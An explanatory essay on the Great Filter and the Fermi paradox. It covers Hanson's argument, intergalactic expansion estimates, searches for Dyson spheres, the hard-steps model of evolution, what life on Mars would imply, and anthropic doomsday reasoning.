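# The Great Filter and what it implies for humanity's and AI's prospects

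## What the silent sky shows, and how large the filter must be

The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely unlikely that lifeless matter will produce an expanding civilization, one that spreads between stars or galaxies and visibly changes what it occupies. The term comes from the economist Robin Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* (1998; first version 1996). The filter may be one step or several. If humanity has already passed it, we have been lucky and may yet spread through space. If much of it still lies ahead, we are unlikely to spread, because something either destroys civilizations like ours or keeps them from spreading.

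Hanson was responding to the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between the vast number of places where civilizations could arise and the absence of any sign of them. In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, so if one in a billion produced an intelligent species, our galaxy would have hundreds of them. They would also have had time to reach us. The galaxy is about ten billion years old, and *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) cites estimates that a species with fairly slow starships could settle the galaxy's disc in 50 million to one billion years.

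### Hanson's argument

Hanson starts from life on Earth, which has spread into whatever habitats it could reach. People have done the same as their technology allowed. Expansion takes only a few willing individuals, and when imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, competing peoples in Europe filled the gap. Hanson then argues that travel between the stars looks feasible, because a rich enough society could almost build slow, self-sufficient starships today, and small self-reproducing machines that travel much faster seem possible within a few centuries. Such expansion would be hard to miss, since colonists would rework asteroids, planets and stars to suit themselves and so change the light that reaches us. Yet astronomers have been very successful at explaining what they see, from the solar system to other galaxies, with ordinary lifeless physics.

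If all of that is right, nobody has started a lasting expansion close enough, and long enough ago, to have reached us. Somewhere between dead matter and such an expansion there must be at least one step that almost nothing gets past. Hanson sketches the path in nine steps, without claiming that the list is complete:

1. a suitable star system, with organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces itself, such as RNA
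3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. animals with big brains that use tools
8. humanity's present stage
9. a "colonization explosion"

An early filter is one located before humanity's present stage. A late filter is one located between that stage and expansion through space.

Biologists have plausible accounts of how each past step could happen without extraordinary luck, and technological optimists have plausible accounts of how humanity could go on to the stars. Hanson argues that these accounts cannot all be right. The chance that a star system produces an expanding civilization is the chance that it gets as far as we have, multiplied by the chance of going on from here, and the silent sky limits how large that product can be. Suppose the limit is one in 10^22. If one star system in a thousand gets as far as humanity,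 then at most one civilization in 10^19 goes on to expand. If only one system in 10^20 gets this far, up to one civilization in a hundred could expand. The easier it was to get this far, the worse our prospects look, which is why Hanson regards evidence of extraterrestrials as probably bad news.

*Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (Rahvar and Rouhani, 2026) expresses the same trade-off in years. The paper finds that if life and intelligence arise readily on Earth-like planets, the lack of contact limits technological civilizations in our galaxy to lifetimes of about 5,000 years or less. This is an upper bound under the paper's most optimistic scenario for life, not a prediction.

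### Where one in 10^22 comes from

The figure comes from the technical appendix to Hanson's essay. Hanson considers expansions that travel at close to the speed of light and asks how many should have reached Earth by now. Let F(t) be the chance, per unit of volume, that a place has given rise to an expansion by time t after the Big Bang. An expansion that began t light years away must have set out at least t years ago, so (ignoring the growth of the universe) the expected number of arrivals is

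∫₀ᵀ 4πt² F(T − t) dt

Here T is the age of the universe less a million years, and 4πt² dt is the volume of a thin shell of space at distance t. Nothing has arrived, so the total is probably not much more than one. If it were five, the chance of seeing no arrivals would be e⁻⁵, or less than 1 percent. Hanson puts the number of stars in the visible universe at about 10^22, so the average chance per star can be no more than about one in 10^22. This is only an upper limit, because the sky would look just as empty if the true chance were one in 10^30.

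A ceiling this low rules out some explanations that sound severe. Suppose life is so rare that each galaxy produces only one civilization. With roughly 100 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, that would still leave 100 billion civilizations, none of which has expanded far enough to reach us. If only one in a million civilizations at our stage escaped nuclear war or ecological collapse, a possibility Hanson considers, 100,000 of them would still expand. Eleven steps that each succeed one time in a hundred would be enough to explain the silence, because together they would let through only one star in 10^22, which is roughly the total number of stars. Hanson guesses that most of the difficulty lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, the part of the path he thinks we understand least.

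### Expansion between galaxies

Much of the 10^22 depends on civilizations being able to travel between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to show that this is only a little harder than travelling between stars. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task people can perform, and then ask what known physics would allow.

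The energy comes from solar collectors orbiting the Sun, built from material mined on Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometer of solar panels on the planet's surface and use the power to mine it, launch the material into space and turn it into collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors deliver a third of the energy they catch, that a tenth of this goes into lifting material off the planet, that half of the material is usable and that each batch takes five years to process and place. Mining speeds up exponentially because each new collector adds power for more mining. Under these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. Half of the planet's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would make an iron sheet half a millimeter thick, which is more than the collectors need.

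Each probe carries a machine that can copy itself using material from an asteroid. Armstrong and Sandberg give this machine a mass of 30 grams, because a one-gram acorn can build a large structure from sunlight and soil, and they take 500 tonnes as an upper limit. Launchers in space, such as magnetic guns, accelerate the probes, which need fuel only to brake. The type of rocket therefore determines how fast they can travel. To allow for collisions with dust, Armstrong and Sandberg assume two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest.

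| Speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket and launch mass | Galaxies within reach from here | Sun's output needed for all launches | Galaxies that could have reached us, starting 1 billion years ago | Starting 5 billion years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | fission, 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 263,000 | 77 million |
| 80% | fusion, 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 1 million | 245 million |
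| 99% | antimatter, 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 1.9 million | 388 million |

With the 500-tonne machine, the same launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is still brief on a cosmic scale. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the weakest part of the design. If large dust grains between the galaxies were ten times as common as they assume, it would be hard to travel beyond our local group of galaxies.

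The figures in the last two columns imply a larger filter. If civilizations could travel only within their own galaxy, an unvisited Earth would show that none of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars had produced an expansion that reached us. If they can cross between galaxies, it shows the same for the stars of up to 388 million other galaxies, or about 10^20 stars. SciTechDaily's report on the paper quoted a claim that the Fermi question becomes tougher "by a factor of billions". That fits the number of galaxies we could reach, but at most a few hundred million could have reached us.

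*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) reaches a similar range with a much simpler model. It has three parameters: how often a galaxy launches self-spreading probes, how fast they travel, and how early the first could start. If the first could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, probes travelling at a tenth of light speed would have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million (one star in 10^17) had ever launched them. Near light speed, one galaxy in a billion (one star in 10^20) would be enough. The second fraction is a thousand times smaller because the volume that probes sweep out grows with the cube of their speed. So, as Hanson also noted, the slower the top speed, the smaller the filter needed to explain the silent sky.

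Kipping cautions that we may learn little from the fact that our own region is untouched, because observers like us could only have arisen in a region that no such front had crossed. More therefore depends on what telescopes can detect elsewhere.

### What astronomers have looked for

A civilization that uses energy on a large scale has to shed heat, which shows up as infrared light. The physicist Freeman Dyson made this point in 1960, and astronomers now use the term "Dyson sphere" for any swarm of energy collectors around a star. Warm dust also glows in the infrared, so it is hard to tell apart from a Dyson sphere.

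Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched data on about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years and found seven faint red ones that gave off more infrared light than expected. The satellite that supplied the infrared data has low resolution, so a second object close to the line of sight can look like part of the star. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, observed two of the seven with the James Webb Space Telescope. Each star had a distant galaxy next to it in the sky that accounted for the excess. They also cite evidence of the same confusion for most of the other candidates.

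Searches of whole galaxies bear more directly on Hanson's argument, since an expanding civilization should in time alter the light of every galaxy it fills. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites an infrared survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilization was using more than 85 percent of the starlight. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) describes another search, of about three million galaxies, that found none wholly enclosed behind a cold screen. For radio beacons that draw on the power of a whole galaxy, *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) puts the upper limit at one in a million moderately large galaxies.

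Curtis and colleagues examined only 129 nearby galaxies, but in far more detail. They modeled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole together across 24 bands of light, from ultraviolet to infrared. Collectors would dim the starlight and add heat, and the model let them look for both effects at once. To test the method, they added artificial signals to the data 1,419 times. In galaxies with little star formation, it could detect collectors that caught as little as 4 to 5 percent of the starlight. None of the real galaxies needed collectors to explain its light. This implies with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies have collectors catching a quarter of their starlight.

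These numbers are well below 10^22. When a search of N galaxies finds nothing, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of galaxies that contain what it was looking for is about 3/N. For three million galaxies, that limit is one in a million, or one success per 10^17 stars, and it applies only to civilizations that enclose a galaxy completely. The remaining factor of 10^5 in Hanson's figure rests on the argument that an expansion anywhere else would have reached us by now or been noticed without a dedicated search.

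A better test may be to look for large patches of altered galaxies far away. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, calculated how large the territory of an intergalactic civilization would look from Earth. In each of 27 scenarios, the nearest one would typically cover between 0.1 and 10 percent of the whole sky, at a distance of around a billion light years. Searches up to then had examined nearby galaxies one by one, which is a poor way to notice such a patch.

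Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that humanity's ordinary radio signals would be detectable from only about 60 light years away, so astronomers could have missed any number of small civilizations like ours. This does not weaken Hanson's argument, which concerns only civilizations that expand, but it means we can infer little from the silence about how many civilizations reach our stage and stop.

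### Staying at home, hiding, and failing to travel

In many proposed explanations, civilizations choose not to expand. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that exponential growth may not be sustainable for any intelligent species. Others suppose that advanced societies stop wanting more territory. Hanson replies that this tendency would have to hold in every civilization and every faction within each, because the few that did expand would be the ones we see. Kipping reports that assuming such uniformity is called the "monocultural fallacy". Armstrong and Sandberg add motives for expansion other than a love of growth. A dissident group might want to escape, or a cautious government might claim distant galaxies only to keep rivals from using them. Their scheme also weakens the sustainability argument, since it needs one burst of effort and no long period of growth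 at home.

A related idea is that expansion is patchy, with settlers stopping at the limit of their range, and that we live in one of the large empty regions they leave. Kipping answers that machines could probably use a wider range of worlds than living settlers could. Patchiness within our galaxy also doesn't explain why other galaxies look untouched.

The possibility that advanced civilizations are hiding is harder to dismiss. In the "zoo hypothesis", they deliberately leave us alone, as people might leave a nature reserve. Hanson objects that the reserve would have to include nearly all the matter we can see, and that someone would have to stop every renegade, since the energy of a single star could power a signal detectable across the universe. But his argument relies on competition among many generations of colonies to weed out the restrained ones, and Armstrong and Sandberg's model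 has far fewer generations. If a civilization launches directly at every galaxy, no colony is more than about two steps from the founders, and an early decision to stay quiet could hold everywhere. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that a first civilization could have seeded our region with discreet probes long ago and suppressed latecomers. In that case at least one civilization got through the filter, which is therefore smaller than the silent sky suggests.

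The last possibility is that nobody can travel between the stars. Interstellar space may be harsher than we think, or machines may not last long enough. Hanson grants this possibility, which would count as a mild late filter because humanity could survive for a very long time but never go far. The limit would have to apply to every technology that any species ever tried, and Armstrong and Sandberg know of no theoretical reason to expect such a limit.

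They also point out that intergalactic travel makes every explanation of the silent sky harder to defend. Each must now account for millions more galaxies, so intelligent life must be rarer than people supposed, or self-destruction must be more reliable. They doubt that self-destruction is so reliable, because the time between acquiring dangerous technologies and finishing the launches could be as short as a few decades, and some civilizations should survive it.

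### Whether the silence should surprise us

Sandberg and colleagues question whether there is a paradox to explain. They criticize how people use the Drake equation, the usual way of estimating the number N of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. The equation multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, the share of those on which life arises, the share of inhabited planets where intelligence develops, the share of intelligent species that become detectable, and how long they stay detectable. People usually put in a single best guess for each factor, which treats the guesses as certain even though some of the factors are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

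"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy case to show how single best guesses can understate the chance of an empty galaxy. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the product one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would then expect 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10^44. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, many times over, the mean is still 100 civilizations, but a minority of very crowded galaxies raises the average, and the median is only about nine. The galaxy is empty in 21 percent of the draws, so an empty galaxy should not astonish us.

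For the real equation, they used ranges based on current science. The widest by far was for the rate at which life originates, which had a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude around one origin per habitable planet. The average N was 27 million, while the median was 0.32. Before taking any observations of the sky into account, they put the probability that we are alone at 52 percent for the galaxy and 38 percent for the observable universe. When they set every factor except the origin of life to the most optimistic value in the literature, these figures fell only to 41 and 32 percent.

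Looking at the sky then raises the probability that we are alone, by an amount that depends on what we take the evidence to be. If the evidence is only that nearby stars show no signals, the probability that we are alone in the galaxy rises only slightly, to 53 percent. If the evidence is that nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy, that probability rises to 99.6 percent, and the probability that we are alone in the observable universe rises to 85 percent.

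In the same calculation, the silence changes the most uncertain factor most, because the factors we already know fairly well have little room to move. The median estimate for the share of habitable planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on the evidence used, while the median lifetime of a civilization falls by a factor of two at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the empty sky is mainly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out or never spread into space. On this view there is still a Great Filter, but it is probably an early one.

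This result depends a good deal on the ranges Sandberg and colleagues chose. They let the share of civilizations that become detectable vary only between 1 and 100 percent, and lifetimes between 100 years and 10 billion. Those limits exclude a late filter of 15 or 20 orders of magnitude, so the silence could hardly have counted as evidence for one. The choice is defensible because a chemical accident can easily be that improbable, while it is hard to name a danger that only one civilization in 10^15 would survive. They acknowledge that their conclusion could change if the chance of becoming detectable turned out to be radically uncertain, or if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the steps in our past to less than seven orders of magnitude.

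## What the history of life on Earth and the search on Mars can show

Sandberg and colleagues placed the filter early mainly because nobody knows how improbable the origin of life is. The history of life on Earth might narrow that uncertainty. But it covers only one planet, and nobody would be here to study it if intelligent life had not evolved.

### Carter's argument

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out a coincidence between the time humans took to appear and the lifetime of the Sun. Humans appeared when Earth was nearly 5 billion years old, about halfway through the Sun's lifetime of roughly 10 billion years. The two times could have differed by many powers of ten, because the pace of evolution depends on mutation and selection, which have no obvious connection to the supply of hydrogen that the Sun's lifetime depends on.

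Carter asked how long evolution would take, on average, to produce intelligent observers on a planet like Earth that stayed habitable forever. If the average time were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared while Earth was young. If it were close to the Sun's lifetime, that would be the same coincidence again, still unexplained. If it is much longer, most planets become uninhabitable before observers evolve. On the few exceptions, observers probably evolve fairly late in the planet's habitable period, so they see the same coincidence we do. Carter chose this last possibility and concluded that observers like us are rare.

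On this view, our ancestors passed through one or more hard steps, which are necessary evolutionary transitions that would be expected to take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Carter's 2007 update of the argument, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares them to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

### Why the timing of a hard step hides its difficulty

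Suppose that n hard steps must happen in order, with average waiting times τ₁ to τₙ. The chance of completing them all by time t is approximately

tⁿ / (n! τ₁τ₂…τₙ)

With four hard steps, doubling the time available multiplies the chance of success by 16, so success tends to come late. The steps' expected waiting times only scale that chance by a constant factor, so they affect how often planets succeed but not when. Among planets that succeed within a habitable window of length W, every way of dividing the window between the n steps and the time left over is equally likely. Each step therefore takes W/(n + 1) on average, as does the time left over.

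Hanson illustrates this with someone who has one hour to open five combination locks in order by trial and error. The first lock has one dial with ten digits, the second has two such dials, and so on.

| Lock | Expected time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
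| Time left over | | 0.24 |

Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. In the successful attempts, the easy locks take about their usual time, but the fifth lock takes no longer than the fourth, although it is ten times harder. Someone who saw only these attempts could not tell which of those two locks was harder.

The same problem affects a popular argument that life begins easily because it appeared early on Earth. Earth had oceans by 4.4 to 4.2 billion years ago, and the earliest evidence of life dates from between 4.1 and 3.5 billion years ago. The astronomer Carl Sagan inferred that life begins easily: "as soon as conditions permit, up it pops". But if six hard steps occurred in a window of 5.5 billion years, the first would have a 29 percent chance of taking 300 million years or less, however improbable it was. An early start is therefore only weak evidence that life begins easily.

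### How many hard steps there were

Hanson used this model to show how an early filter could explain the silent sky. He estimated from the spacing of major changes in the fossil record that there were seven to nine hard steps, typically about 0.3 billion years apart. His candidates include the origin of life, complex cells, sex, multicellular animals, eggs that could survive on land, and language. If nine such steps had expected waiting times averaging thirty billion years, each took about a hundredth of its expected time. Hanson adds two more factors of a hundredth, one for the share of stars that are suitable and one for our chance of surviving what is ahead and remaining free to expand. Together, the eleven factors are enough to explain the silence. Most of the filter is behind us in this account, but we still have only a one percent chance of getting through the rest.

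The calculation is only rough, because a step can run late if the others are quick. For nine steps that each take 30 billion years on average, the formula above gives a chance of about 4 in 10^13 that all are completed within a window of 5.2 billion years, while Hanson's multiplication implies one in 10^18. The average would have to be about 125 billion years per step for the formula to give one in 10^18.

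The model can also be tested against Earth's future. Hanson's version predicted that about 0.3 billion habitable years remain. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of 1.0 to 1.9 billion years before heat or a shortage of carbon dioxide ends the biosphere, or at least most plant life on land. If Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, the full habitable window, W, is 5.2 to 6.1 billion years. With n hard steps, the average time left after the last one is W/(n + 1), so the estimates fit about four steps for the shorter window and two for the longer one. Nine steps would leave only 0.5 or 0.6 billion years on average. But the time left varies widely around its average, and nine steps would still give a 15 percent chance of at least 1.0 billion years remaining in the shorter window and a 3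 percent chance of at least 1.9 billion in the longer one.

Carter's estimate has changed in the same way. In 1983 he thought the Sun would keep Earth habitable for another 5 billion years, which suggested one or two hard steps. The estimate is now only about a billion years, and he favors five or six steps.

None of this shows how much of the filter is behind us. Four steps can account for as much of it as nine if each of the four is harder, and the dates when the steps happened hardly depend on how hard they were.

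### Estimating the waiting times

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues took four transitions as given (life, complex cells, sex and intelligence) and used their dates to estimate the expected wait for each. They used a Bayesian method, starting with a prior probability for every possible waiting time and adjusting it according to how well that waiting time fits the dates. The priors gave equal weight to every order of magnitude from about five minutes (roughly the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide) to 10^19 years. They also corrected for the fact that we could not observe these dates unless all four transitions had happened in time.

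The dates count strongly against short expected waits, since a transition that took a billion years is unlikely to have an expected wait of only a tenth of that. They do not count against long waits in the same way, because once a wait is much longer than Earth's lifetime, lengthening it further does not change the dates that survivors should see. Updating on the dates lowered the probability that a planet like Earth has a better than one percent chance of producing intelligence from 18 percent to 0.03 percent. It raised the probability that the chance is below one in 10^24 from 29 to 89 percent.

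That last figure depends heavily on the upper limit of the priors. The dates can show that some waits probably exceed Earth's lifetime, but they cannot distinguish a hundred billion years from a hundred trillion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore worked out what someone would have to assume to avoid their conclusion. One would have to rule out, from the start, any expected wait longer than about 16 billion years to get even a 10 percent probability that intelligence has a better than one in ten chance of arising on a planet like Earth. They consider this unreasonable when so little is known about how the transitions happened. Their result is a good reason not to be confident that intelligent life is common, but it does not measure how rare intelligent life is.

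Some discoveries could overturn the result. A transition that happened twice independently cannot be astronomically improbable, and multicellular life seems to have arisen more than 40 times. Evidence that life began within about five million years of Earth becoming habitable would similarly count against life's origin being that improbable. Evidence that Earth will stay habitable for much longer than expected would do the same for all the transitions. The result also reverses under the self-indication assumption, which makes a possible world more probable in proportion to the number of observers in it who could be you. This assumption favors worlds in which intelligence evolves easily.

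### Were the steps improbable at all?

Mills and colleagues, a group of Earth scientists and astronomers, question whether there were any hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. They accept that these look like hard steps, because each seems to have happened once and they are fairly evenly spaced, 0.84 billion years apart on average, with the longest gap only two to three times the shortest. But they argue that something can happen only once without being improbable.

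A transition may appear to have happened only once because other lineages that made it died out. Over a billion years ago, a complex cell took in a photosynthesizing bacterium, and its descendants include all land plants. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar between 90 and 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthesizing species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had died out in the distant past, we would probably never have heard of them. The first lineage to succeed may also fill the niche and keep later ones out, or change the environment so that the transition cannot happen again. For example, life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and photosynthesis later destroyed those conditions.

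Mills and colleagues attribute the long wait for these transitions to the environment, especially oxygen. Humans can live permanently only where oxygen is at least 53 percent of today's level, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 percent of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals probably had to wait for an earlier rise in oxygen, between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. Evolution may have moved quickly each time conditions allowed. Carter had dismissed this possibility because he could not think of a reason for such a long delay.

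The explanation works best for humans. If our window opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years or more, we arrived in the first third of it, as we would expect if no hard step remained. It works less well for the origins of life and photosynthesis, which did not need oxygen. For those, Mills and colleagues offer only tentative suggestions, such as cooling oceans or the growth of dry land. Complex cells also seem to have appeared a few hundred million years after there was enough oxygen for them.

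What caused oxygen to rise also matters. Carter, following the paleontologist William Schopf, suggests that biological innovations such as photosynthesis and sex drove the rise. If those innovations were hard steps, the oxygen record reflects when they occurred and is not an alternative explanation. Mills and colleagues answer that, in some models, oxygen was bound to rise once photosynthesis existed. They acknowledge that if the rise was itself improbable, there would still be hard steps, but they would be geological.

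Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried including the delay in their calculation. They assumed that one transition was impossible until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence was impossible until there were vertebrates on land. This made fast transitions more plausible, but the calculation still assigned more than 60 percent of the probability to chances below one in 10^12. This result, too, depends heavily on the priors.

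Mills and colleagues say they have proposed a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but have not refuted that model. If there were no hard steps, astronomers should find oxygen-rich atmospheres on many Earth-like planets that are old enough, and signs of technology on some. If the origin of life is a hard step, they should rarely find gases produced by life.

Kipping thinks the criticism by Mills and colleagues has weakened the impact of Hanson's later work on expanding civilizations, which assumes hard steps. Mills and colleagues go further and describe the Great Filter as depending on the hard-steps model. But Hanson's argument from the silent sky requires only that the whole path be improbable, for whatever reason. The alternative Mills and colleagues propose is encouraging for the search for alien life, but if every biological step behind us was likely, more of the filter must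 lie in the conditions a planet starts with, such as its mass and composition, or in our future, which is a worrying possibility.

In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) defend two hard steps, the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to the two Carter first proposed. A genetic code is useless without molecular machinery to read it, but the code contains the instructions for building that machinery, so both must arise together and keep each other stable. Using game theory, they argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads to such an arrangement and that small disturbances push a population off them. This gives a reason why a step might be intrinsically difficult, which the step's date and uniqueness cannot do. However, they present the argument as a conjecture, and life could still be likely to take a narrow path given a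 billion years and a whole ocean.

### Why a lifeless Mars would be good news

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Where Are They?* (2008) that life on another planet would be better evidence of how common life is than life on Earth. All observers will find that life arose on their own planet, whether life is common or extremely rare, so its origin on Earth does not show which is true. Nothing guaranteed that life would arise on Mars. If it started there independently, it started twice in one solar system and has presumably started millions of times across the galaxy. The filter would then be very unlikely to be at life's origin and more likely to lie ahead of us.

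More complex fossils on Mars would be worse news, because they would show that more of the steps behind us are easy. Bacteria would show this only for the earliest steps. Bostrom calls the discovery of a vertebrate-like skeleton "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover", because it would show that nearly all the steps behind us are easy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose that most of the filter lies in one of three places, with prior probabilities of 50 percent for the origin of life, 30 percent for the steps between simple life and us, and 20 percent for a late filter. If the filter is at the origin of life, Mars almost certainly never had life of its own. If it is in either of the other two places, suppose there is a 25 percent chance that Mars once had life and we would find it. For the last column, suppose also that 27 of the 30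 percentage points for the steps between simple life and us belong to steps that a vertebrate-like animal would already have passed.

| Location of the filter | Invented prior | No life found | Independent microbes found | Independent vertebrate-like animals found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 50% | 57% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Between simple life and us | 30% | 26% | 60% | 13% |
| Ahead of us | 20% | 17% | 40% | 87% |

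Finding microbes on Mars would double the probability of a late filter, while finding the planet lifeless would lower it by only three percentage points. A lifeless Mars is weak evidence against a late filter because, on these numbers, Mars would probably have been lifeless anyway. If we were 90 percent sure that Mars would have had detectable life unless the filter were at life's origin, finding none would cut the probability of a late filter from 20 percent to under 4 percent.

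The table also shows that finding microbes on Mars would leave a good chance that the filter is behind us, possibly at the evolution of complex cells. Bostrom notes that complex cells took about 1.8 billion years to evolve from simple ones and, as far as we know, did so only once. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that intelligence could be very rare even if life starts easily. A lifeless Mars would not make us safe either, because there could be a large filter behind us and another ahead, as Bostrom accepts.

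The argument also fails if life travelled between the two planets, perhaps inside rocks thrown up by impacts. Carter thinks it very plausible that our ancestors began on Mars. In that case Martian microbes would be our relatives, and we would still know of only one origin. Hanson adds that even two separate origins could mislead us if Earth and Mars had shared some environment that most planets lack.

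### The rock from Jezero Crater

NASA's Perseverance rover has found what may be traces of ancient life on Mars. *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025) describes mudstones containing organic carbon in an old river valley. Dark specks 0.1 to 0.2 millimeters across are scattered through the rock, along with larger spots where chemical reactions took place. Both are rich in iron phosphate and iron sulfide, probably the minerals vivianite and greigite. The reactions seem to have happened at low temperatures after the mud settled and to have involved the organic carbon.

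According to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025), the combination may justify calling the rock a candidate biosignature, meaning a feature that life might have produced. Non-living chemistry might also have produced it. *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (Inyama, June 2026) reports complex organic carbon that could also have come from either source.

The rover has drilled a core, named Sapphire Canyon, from the mudstone. Hurowitz and colleagues conclude that laboratories on Earth could make the measurements needed to determine how the minerals, carbon and textures formed. Bostrom's argument would also require showing that any Martian life was unrelated to ours. Minerals alone could not show this, so scientists would probably need to find surviving molecules built differently from those in life on Earth.

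NASA has no approved plan for collecting the core. *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agency ended its earlier sample-return mission because the estimated cost had reached $11 billion. A new team will start work in January 2027. Its final report is due in the winter of 2027–2028, according to *NASA kick-starts a fresh push to bring Mars samples home* (David, 2026). China plans to launch its own sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, in 2028 and return Martian samples to Earth in 2031.

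## Arguments from our own existence that the filter lies ahead

The self-indication assumption, which reverses Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' result, treats our existence as evidence about how many civilizations there are. Philosophers disagree about whether to use it, and the choice greatly affects where we should expect the filter to be.

### Two rules for reasoning from our existence

The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each possible world by the number of observers in it who could be you. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among, considering only those who actually exist.

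Mark Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, uses an example from the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You are in one of the rooms but don't know its number. SIA makes tails about 99 percent likely, because a hundred times as many people could be you. SSA, with everyone in the rooms as the reference class, leaves the odds even. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten. SIA now gives even odds, since both worlds have ten people in those rooms. SSA makes heads 99 percent likely, because a random person is certain to be in one of those rooms after heads but has only a one percent chance of being there after tails.

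If we replace room numbers with the order in which humans are born, the SSA reasoning becomes the Doomsday Argument: our place in that order would be surprisingly early if humanity had a vast future, so humanity probably doesn't have one. SIA cancels this argument exactly, but SIA combined with the Great Filter produces another doomsday argument.

### Grace's argument

Katja Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, compared possible worlds with the filter in different places. The sky is silent, so the whole filter must be large. More civilizations reach our stage in worlds where most of the filter comes after it. The self-indication assumption (SIA) makes worlds with many observers at our stage more probable, so the past filter is probably small and the rest must lie ahead.

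SIA cancels the ordinary Doomsday Argument but not Grace's. In the ordinary argument, every possible world has the same number of people in our position and only the number who come later varies, whereas in Grace's argument the number in our position is unknown.

Xu gives a simple model in which a star's chance of producing a civilization at our stage, multiplied by that civilization's chance of expanding, is 10^-10. The first factor in the model is equally likely to be any of the eleven powers of ten from 10^-10 to 1. SIA multiplies the weight of each possibility by the number of civilizations it implies.

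| Chance that a star produces a civilization like ours | Chance that it then expands | Probability before SIA | Probability after SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-10 | 9.1% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 10^-9 | 9.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10^-8 | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^-7 | 9.1% | 0.09% |
| all seven lower values | 10^-6 to 1 | 64% | 0.01% |

The self-indication assumption (SIA) can outweigh even strong prior optimism. Xu quotes Grace's example of someone who gives a one in a billion chance that half the filter lies ahead, and otherwise expects a future filter of at most one power of ten. If the total filter is 10^22, the pessimistic view implies about 10^10 times as many civilizations at our stage, so SIA turns odds of a billion to one against that view into ten to one in its favor.

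The top rows of the table can't be right as they stand, because if nearly every star had produced a civilization, we should have noticed some neighbors. Xu concludes that SIA pushes the first factor only as high as it can go without making our empty-looking galaxy very unlikely. If that limit were one star in a million, SIA would give that value a 90 percent probability, and a civilization's chance of expanding would be one in 10,000. That late filter is much weaker than one in 10^10, but still grim. The limit may be fairly high, since astronomers could easily have missed civilizations like ours.

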